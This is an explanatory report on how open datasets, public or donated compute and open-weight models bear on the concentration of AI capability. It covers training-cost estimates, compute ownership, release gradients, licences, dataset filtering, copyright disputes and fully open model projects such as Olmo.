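# Open datasets, shared computing and open-weight models as a counterweight to the concentration of AI capability

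## What it takes to build a frontier model, and what "open" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. In 2026 a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and they mostly sell access over the internet without releasing the models themselves. Customers can query a closed model but cannot inspect it, and they lose access if the owner withdraws it. Open datasets, public or pooled computers, and models that anyone can download are attempts to let more people build and run capable systems. How much these efforts achieve depends on which ingredients of a model one group can share with another, and on what a developer releases when it calls a model "open".

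The first organised open projects were responses to particular closed models. In 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 only through a programming interface, and that July a few volunteers on the chat platform Discord founded EleutherAI to build an open counterpart. They published a training dataset, the Pile, and then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J. LAION, a German non-profit, formed in 2021 after OpenAI had released an image-recognition model, CLIP, without the captioned pictures used to train it. LAION's volunteers collected their own captioned pictures and eventually produced the dataset LAION-5B. In BigScience, a larger project coordinated by the company Hugging Face and funded by the French government, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year on the multilingual model BLOOM (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Big companies were meanwhile becoming less open.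 Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that the open ones came mostly from small organisations founded to release models openly.

### The inputs, and which of them anyone can copy

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers need data, compute, skilled staff and, for the later stages of training, feedback.

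Data is the easiest input to share because copying a dataset costs almost nothing, though copyright and privacy law limit who may publish one. Code and published methods can also be copied for almost nothing.

Training and running a model takes compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. A chip working on one lab's model for an hour is unavailable to everyone else for that hour. Staff are scarce in the same way. Papers spread some of what researchers know, but companies still compete to hire them. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers Meta was trying to recruit, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

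Developers can keep only some of the benefits of feedback to themselves. After pre-training, in which a model learns from a broad body of text or images, developers use human ratings, automatic grading and lessons from real use to turn it into a useful assistant. Seger and colleagues observe that a developer that distributes a model widely learns of more uses and misuses than it could have imagined internally. Whoever operates the service gains that knowledge. But a model's answers are text that others can train on, a practice known as distillation. Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, did this openly with its model Inkling. The final training phase used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

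The finished weights are also a file, which is why releasing them matters so much. Anyone who downloads them gets the product of someone else's compute, staff and feedback, but not the means to make the next model.

### What one training run costs

A simple rule gives the compute for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments (or pieces of image and sound) that the model processes. The factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or 4. Researchers have commonly used the approximation since 2020, according to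 *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025).

Inkling makes a good worked example because its developer published the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. The model is a "mixture of experts": it sends each token to 6 of 256 specialised blocks, plus 2 that handle every token, so most of the parameters sit idle at any moment. Only the active ones count towards N. The training data came to 45 trillion tokens, as Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports. So:

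6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Estimating what this costs requires some assumptions. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. No training run sustains that maximum. Assuming 20% of it, one chip delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and the run needs roughly 7.8 million chip-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips.

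OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the bill by the average fleet gives a price of around $1.70 per chip-hour, or about $2.20 after the roughly 30% rise in prices since then. At that rate, Inkling's training run would cost about $17 million, or half that if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum. This is only an order-of magnitude estimate, because a smaller customer than OpenAI would probably pay more per hour and Thinking Machines trained on newer Nvidia hardware than the H100.

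The figure also covers only one successful run. It excludes failed runs, experiments, salaries, data purchases and much of post-training, which together cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs for 2025 totaled $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Inkling's $17 million would be 0.4% of that research and training figure. Spending has since risen steeply, and Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

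Inkling is not a frontier model either. In Thinking Machines Lab's own comparison, it scored 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of practical programming, against 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yet even this developer has needed a great deal of computing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in March 2026 the lab agreed to buy at least a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia hardware. That is more than half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A well-funded consortium could pay for a single run like Inkling's, but paying for the years of experiments that lead to a frontier model would be harder.

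### Who holds the compute

The research group Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips and who uses them, and the two lists differ. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

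The labs that train frontier models often rent the chips they use. The estimates of chip use below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mainly Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's |
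| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mainly Amazon's and Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

On these numbers, OpenAI's fleet could supply Inkling's 7.8 million chip-hours in under five hours. Yet the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves plenty of chips for other people to run downloaded models. This spare capacity may shrink. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint share of 20%, keep growing a third faster than the world's stock, and use about 80% of it within five years. The same few cloud companies also own most of the remaining chips, and they both rent to the closed labs and host open-weight models.

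### Degrees of openness

Solaiman arranges releases along a gradient with six steps. At the closed end, outsiders can only read about a system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. In a staged release, the developer releases a model gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or chat window. Access through a programming interface (API) lets other software send queries and sometimes lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). With a downloadable model, the developer releases the weights but withholds something else, typically the training data. A fully open release includes the weights, data, code and documentation. Models that outsiders can reach only through a website or an API are usually called "closed", and downloadable ones "open-weight".

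Model releases that fall between fully closed and fully open do not always stay restricted. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

The label "open source" is contested. The Open Source Initiative, the American body that has defined the term for software since 1998, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI in 2024. The Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) summarises it in one line as four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and the code for training and running the model. Because some data is private or under copyright, the developer need only describe the data in enough detail for others to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition is therefore stricter than "open-weight" and looser than "fully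 open". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, instead reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data, such as the OLMo family he helped build.

Inkling meets neither standard. Anyone may download and alter it, but outsiders could not rebuild it. The developer describes the training data only as public, bought from third parties or machine-generated, and Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation.

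Running Inkling is not easy either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning the practical resources and skills people need to use a released component. At 16-bit precision, each of Inkling's 975 billion parameters takes two bytes of chip memory, whether or not it is active, so the model needs about 2 terabytes. That requires 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 8 for a compressed version. Most users will rent the hardware or buy the model's output from a hosting company.

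### What the licences allow

Weights come with a licence, and the conditions vary a good deal. The examples here are from Lambert's lecture of October 2026.

Permissive licences let people use, change, sell and pass on a model provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, use the MIT licence. Inkling, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0.

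Other developers set revenue limits. For example, a company that sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Such a clause hardly affects universities or small businesses, but it does affect large hosting companies, which are best placed to undercut the developer's price for its own model.

Meta's Llama licences forbid certain applications, and the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 even reserved Google's right to restrict use remotely. Some licences also require branding, such as a "Built with Llama" notice.

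It is uncertain how much of this a court would enforce. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, points out in its overview *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that copyright may not cover weights at all. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright lose their legal basis. Terms also change between versions. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are tighter than those for K2.

### Four things that can be concentrated

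Complaints about concentration in AI combine at least four things: the ability to train frontier models, the ability to run and adapt them, the revenue, and the power to decide how AI is used. An open-weight release mostly helps people run and adapt models. It does little to help them train their own, which requires other measures such as open data and public computing. Its effect on revenue is indirect, since a free model may push prices down while the companies with the chips still profit.

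Seger and colleagues drew similar distinctions between the things AI companies mean by "democratising AI". They found four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider spread of profits, and wider influence over governance, the decisions about who may build, share and use AI and for what. "Development" in their sense includes both training a model and adapting one. The difference matters here because downloadable weights let people adapt a model they could never have trained.

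They argue that governance comes first. Wider use, development and profit-sharing all increase access, which can do harm as well as good. A tool for discovering drugs, for instance, can also find new toxins, and everyone can have the medicines even if only a few people operate the tool. Whether wider access is desirable therefore depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, and if they would choose restriction, then restriction is the democratic outcome. Researchers rarely discuss this question. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reviewed papers that use the word and found that 75% of those with democratisation as an explicit theme never state its goal. In the rest, it mostly means easier access and use.

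The argument counts against a common defence of open release. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, justified publishing its model by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the technology. But publishing the model was also one company's decision, and it bound everyone else. One reply is that once the weights are out, the company no longer makes the later decisions about the model, whereas under closed access it does. Seger and colleagues also describe ways to put such decisions to the public. National institutions have authority only within their borders, and open consultations attract a self-selected public. Representative deliberation is meant to avoid both problems. A panel drawn by lot to mirror the affected population, or even the whole world's, hears experts and then makes recommendations. By 2023, Meta had already run national and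 transnational pilots and scaled them up to a near-global process. However, the developer still usually decides whether to release a model's weights.

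## Open datasets: how they are made and what they leave out

A good dataset takes months of experiments to make, and most of the text in it belongs to other people. Nearly all open text datasets start from the archive of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has collected public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl reports that its August 2026 crawl alone covers 2.14 billion pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), but this takes resources and expertise that few other groups have.

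### From web pages to training text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built the dataset Dolma 3 to train its Olmo 3 models, and published the data along with the code that produced it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) records how much text remained after each processing step.

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and advertisements, so dataset builders start by extracting the readable text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and that models trained on it scored worse than models trained on text newly extracted from the raw pages. The Allen Institute team also extracted text from the raw pages, using 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024.

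Simple rules then removed most of the material. The team dropped pages from sites blocklisted as spam or pornography, then documents that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and then everything that a language classifier did not recognise as English. The rest still contained many duplicates, because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly and websites copy one another.

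| Stage of Dolma 3 | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 |

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near copies, such as the same article with a different footer, require a method called MinHash. In FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token dataset that Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face, the program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses them into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as copies if all 8 numbers match in any one group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that the two have in common, each number matches with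 probability s, and the chance of catching the pair is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This catches about 5% of pairs that share half their sequences, 77% of pairs that share three-quarters, and practically all pairs that share 90%.

The Allen Institute team next sorted the web documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 bands of quality. The classifier measured quality narrowly, by how much a text resembled chatbot conversations and explanations written for laypeople rather than ordinary web pages. The team added code, mathematics, Wikipedia and academic PDFs. They had collected 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million, after discarding, among other things, documents that held private information, such as bank statements. The whole pool came to 9.3 trillion tokens.

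To decide the proportions, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. They picked the mixture with the best predicted result among those that repeated no source more than about four to seven times. The final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% are web text, 14% come from PDFs and 7% are code. Reaching that share of code required using the available code about three times.

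The release includes the pool, the mix and a 150-billion-token sample for people with less compute. Such releases save later projects a lot of work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model with a fully auditable training run, took 450 billion tokens from four public collections and relied mostly on their makers' filters. It did no deduplication of its own, so any pages that two of the collections shared stayed in twice.

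### Testing filters on small models

Dataset makers test a filter by training models with and without it, because reading a few pages doesn't show whether it helps. Penedo and colleagues used models of 1.71 billion parameters. They trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data and compared average scores on eight standard tests. They started from more than 50 statistics about documents, turned 16 of them into candidate filters, and kept three. One drops documents in which no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together the three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The full programme took more than 70 models and 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $160,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

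Penedo and colleagues expected removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots to help, but in their tests it barely did. When they looked at a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Apparently, pages that appear in many crawls tend to be better than pages that appear in only one. They instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion of 36 trillion tokens, and further filters reduced that to 15 trillion. The Allen Institute team, who knew that duplication is a weak sign of quality, removed copies everywhere and then repeated the best documents.

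Stricter filters raise scores more on some tests but discard more of the web. For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's open-weight Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The subset has a larger share of text about history and teaching, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel.

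It is less certain that any of this carries over to large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared datasets by how well models trained on them predicted text. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results when compute was small and the best when it was large. If this holds generally, small tests lead open projects to choose filters that a frontier lab would do better without, and only groups with a lot of compute can check whether a filter helps at that scale. The filters still help people who train small models.

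### From the Pile to the Common Pile

The groups that built the early open datasets took a relaxed view of copyright. EleutherAI's Pile, released at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, got the host to take Books3 down.

EleutherAI then worked with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and others on a successor that avoids the problem. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text that were competitive with Meta's first and second Llama models of the same size.

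A developer can use openly licensed text to make a language model of roughly 2023 quality without using anyone's work against their wishes. Making a much better model from this text alone would be difficult, partly because there is too little of it. Dolma 3's web text averages about 4.5 bytes per token. At that ratio, 8 terabytes of openly licensed text is less than 2 trillion tokens, compared with Inkling's 45 trillion. Openly licensed text also includes little of the work that copyright covers most thoroughly, such as recent books and journalism.

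### Billions of pictures and captions

LAION's volunteers built an image dataset by searching Common Crawl's pages for pictures with "alt text", the description that web designers add for people who cannot see the image. They downloaded the pictures, used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each one matched its description, and discarded about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that 5.85 billion image-text pairs remained, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

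LAION published the links, the captions and various scores, but not the images, which each user has to download. This way, LAION avoids storing and distributing other people's images. However, users who download in different years get different datasets, because some links stop working.

LAION's dataset let outsiders rebuild what OpenAI had not released. Researchers used it to train open counterparts of CLIP, and Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, was trained on subsets of it. LAION still depended on OpenAI, because it could not have filtered the captions so cheaply without CLIP's published weights.

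### Websites restrict crawling

Web text is becoming harder to use. A site's owner can forbid crawling in the terms of service or list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which search engines respect although it has no legal force. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how both kinds of restriction had changed on the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and an earlier version of Dolma, three widely used datasets. They sampled the 3,950 sites that contributed the most text and 10,000 sites drawn at random. For each site, they retrieved monthly copies of the robots.txt file and the terms from the Internet Archive, from January 2016 to April 2024.

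In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler from sites holding about 1% of the tokens. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted about half of all tokens.

Longpre and colleagues count a site as restricted if it bars any one of the organisations they tracked, so the share of text closed to a particular crawler is smaller than their totals. On the largest sites behind C4, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl and Anthropic from 13.3%, and Meta from 4.1%. The estimates for terms of service are rough, and the margin of error for RefinedWeb is 30 percentage points either way. Many sites also have inconsistent rules, for instance a ban on crawlers in their terms but no robots.txt file.

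Old text stays in circulation after a site adds a new restriction. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, an image-text dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and found that 353,000 of the source sites' robots.txt files now name Common Crawl's bot. The owners probably objected after the bot had already visited. For now, makers of open datasets mainly lose access to new text, especially news.

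### The dispute over Common Crawl

Publishers have since objected to Common Crawl itself. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl was supplying AI companies with paywalled articles and had misled publishers who asked for their work to be removed. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that The Atlantic said had benefited.

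Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the crawler does not log in anywhere or go behind paywalls. Both accounts can be true, because many news sites send the whole article to every visitor and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's bot does not run the script, so it saves the full text.

Skrenta's explanation of how Common Crawl handles removals largely supports the publishers' complaint. He writes that nobody can edit the archive files without breaking them, so when publishers ask for pages to be removed, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. Anyone who downloads the old files still gets the articles.

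In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC (Bloomberg Law, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, demanded that the archive stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it had. The main legal argument in its letter was that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that a publisher should not have to ask for its work back (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026). Skrenta had told The Atlantic that people who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there.

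The publishers are right that the archive helps large companies. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times cited Common Crawl as 60% of the training mix for GPT-3. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated to the foundation, although Skrenta says their gifts are a small fraction of its needs. But the publishers' remedy would hurt open-dataset projects more. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance calls for terms of use that prohibit all AI uses of the archive. Those terms would cover Dolma and FineWeb as much as ChatGPT, but OpenAI could keep using its own crawler.

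### What the courts have decided

American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and in June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied it to language models. William Alsup held that fair use covered Anthropic's training on books it had bought, but not its library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales, but he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win.

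Rights holders keep filing new suits. Publishers of nearly 400 newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026 over copying they called a "death knell" for local journalism, according to London Mercury's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. In November, the New York Times and three other papers sued Brave, a browser and search company, for allegedly selling scraped articles to AI firms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits that month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a review for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance.

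Neither of the 2025 rulings settles the legal position of people who make open datasets. Unlike a company that copies text and keeps it, an open project gives the copies to everybody, which looks much more like ordinary publishing. FineWeb's permissive licence does not help, because it covers rights in the collection and not the copyright in each page.

European law is more favourable to non-profits, at least in Germany. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency whose terms forbade automated collection. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the case under an exception for scientific research. It held that building a free dataset counts as research even if companies later use it. The Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025, and added that the agency's written objection was not machine-readable by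 the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The judgments cover only the copying needed to compile the dataset, not training a model on it. The research exception also lets an organisation share its copies only with a limited circle of other researchers, so it still matters that LAION chose to publish links to the images rather than copies.

### Do licensing deals favour rich labs?

Large developers are buying permission to use text rather than waiting for the courts. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, cost $2.75 million, less than a twentieth of Google's reported annual payment to Reddit. Even if a rich donor paid for a similar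 deal, it would not be enough for an open dataset, because these deals allow one company to use the text and an open project would need the right to pass it on to everyone.

Blocking has a similar bias. Of the sites that block at least one of the crawlers Longpre and colleagues tracked, 83% block Common Crawl's, 72% block Google's AI crawler and 52% block Meta's. Sites are thus more likely to block Common Crawl, whose archive non-profits depend on, than two of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI is blocked even more often, at 92%, but it can pay for access to data.

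Nobody has shown publicly how much licensed text improves a model. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites supply nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, while fewer than 1% of sampled ChatGPT conversations concerned news. Licensed journalism may help models answer questions about current events more than it improves their general ability. There is good evidence that licensing deals give rich labs better access to text, but much less evidence that the deals give them more capable models.

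Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, share the worry about exclusive agreements. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two groups that favour open access to information, but they also accept the publishers' grievance that sites used to offer free content in return for credit and visitors, and AI companies provide neither. An exemption for open projects would leave the people who wrote the material unpaid, and commercial labs can train on whatever those projects publish. Some publishers now want to charge for the copying. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that they have added terms to their websites that allow crawling only for search, and that they plan to sue companies that ignore the invoice.

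Rules meant to help authors can also hurt small developers. California's bill AB 412 would make AI developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that nobody can comply because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. He also argues that trying to comply would entrench the largest companies. Longpre and colleagues suggest a more modest change that would let site owners specify permitted uses, such as search or non-commercial AI, rather than only name crawlers. This would avoid shutting out academics by accident, as happens now. But an open archive would still have no way to stop companies from downloading what it makes available to researchers.

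### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He compared the linked pictures with databases of known abuse images and used classifiers to look for others. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, mainly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped confirm more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford, the Canadian centre and the British Internet Watch Foundation.

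Defenders of open data point out that Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its links. Outsiders cannot run the same check on closed developers' image collections, and many companies that release weights also say little about their data. But LAION had distributed the links for 21 months, and anyone who downloaded the full set of pictures in that time may have acquired illegal images of real children. Developers had also trained widely used image generators on parts of the dataset, and withdrawing it did not recall those models or the downloaded copies.

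In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography and depictions of rape in LAION's previous, smaller dataset. LAION released LAION-5B with scores that flag probable sexual content, but largely left the filtering to users. In 2024 it matched the dataset against lists of known images, which it could have done before the first release. The material came to light because the dataset was open, but openness did not require LAION to publish the links unchecked.

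### Conversations, feedback and practice tasks

Even a perfect copy of the web would leave out much of what turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant. People use chatbots for things they seldom publish. To compare chatbot use with web content, Longpre and colleagues categorized a sample from WildChat, a public set of a million conversations whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. More than 30% of the sampled conversations asked for creative writing, which is scarce in the web data. The sample probably over-represents technical users, since the service ran on a site for AI developers. Still, researchers have few alternatives, because OpenAI and its competitors keep their own, far larger logs private.

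Expert feedback is equally hard to find. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released Dolci, a collection of post-training data that contains worked examples with long chains of reasoning, pairs of better and worse answers that teach a model what to prefer, and problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the successful ones. Other models wrote much of this material. For many of the pairs, the team took the better answer from a strong open-weight model and the worse one from a weak model, whereas a large company might pay professionals to judge the answers. This method is cheap and works well enough to make Olmo 3 competitive with other models of its size, but it passes on existing models' abilities without adding expert knowledge.

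Access to both pre-training and post-training data also allows better science. Ettinger and colleagues note that when researchers apply reinforcement learning to models with secret training data, rewards unrelated to the right answer sometimes work as well as correct ones, perhaps because the model had already seen the test questions. With Olmo 3, they could search the training data and remove such questions from the practice problems.

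The largest gap is probably in practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model carries out a task with tools and a program checks the result. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. Open efforts have begun on a much smaller scale. In 2025 researchers at Princeton and Stanford released SWE-smith, a set of about 50,000 programming tasks made by planting bugs in public software. That August the start-up Prime Intellect opened a website where anyone can share environments. These projects do best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. A realistic legal or medical task needs an expert to write it and decide what counts as doing it well.

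## Fully open models and the public or donated computers that train them

An open dataset is little use for pre-training without a large computer. Since 2022, a few non-profits, universities and public laboratories have gained access to such a computer, usually through a government or a technology company, and have published the full record of how they trained their models. These fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight models, but outsiders can learn more from them.

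### What outsiders can do with a full release

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's final weights why it behaves as it does. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and logs, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

With all of these, another team can repeat the run. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on Google's chips with different software. They started from the same untrained weights as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens. The model's prediction error followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level. At one point Google's version seemed to be doing better than the original because a bug in the data-loading program had let it memorise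 some of the training data. Tests on text held back from training revealed the problem. Without Ai2's results to compare against, the engineers might have mistaken the bug's effect for an improvement.

This check was not fully independent, because Ai2's team is among the authors. Google has also yet to run the later training stages. Few others could afford to repeat the exercise. It takes about 214,000 H100-hours, or $430,000 at $2 an hour, assuming the 7,700 tokens a second per chip that Ettinger and colleagues report for the original run.

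Searching the training data for the source of a behaviour takes much less computing. Yuan He and colleagues did this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which examines why language models accept a fact in one form and reject it in another. "France borders Andorra" and "Andorra borders France" are equivalent, but "France" is a far more common name. The researchers took pairs like this from a public database of facts and counted how often each name appeared in Dolma, the data used to train the early Olmo models. The models recognised a fact more reliably when the common name came first and the rare one second. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. Some apparent failures of logic therefore come from how often a name appears in the training data. The team could not have counted the names with the weights alone, and Yuan He says in Ai2's *Open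 by design* (2026) that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since traced a broader ability, reasoning about social situations. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they found that writing about people, with plenty of dialogue, had an outsized influence on how well the model does this.

Researchers can use checkpoints to run controlled experiments. EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind the Pile, took checkpoints of several of its Pythia models from 93% of the way through training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining data, and trained the last stretch again. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on a standard test. Because nothing else had changed, the team could attribute the difference to the pronouns.

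### Who supplied the computers

The last column of this table gives the result of the 6 × N × D rule for each project's largest model. For comparison, Inkling's figure is about 110 in the same units.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Who paid for it or lent it | Compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 A100s | French state | 3.9 |
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | Up to 256 A100s | Stability AI | 0.2 |
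| First OLMo (2024) | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | AMD chips on Finland's LUMI; a second copy on rented A100s | EuroHPC and Ai2 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 7 to 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion | H100s, partly on Google Cloud | Ai2 | 12 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | 5.5 trillion for the larger | 1,024 H100s | Ai2 | 11 |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Swiss state | 63 |
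| Marin (2025) | 8 and 32 billion | 6.4 trillion for the larger | Google's TPU chips | Google | 12 |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion for the largest | 128 B300s | Ai2 | 0.9 |

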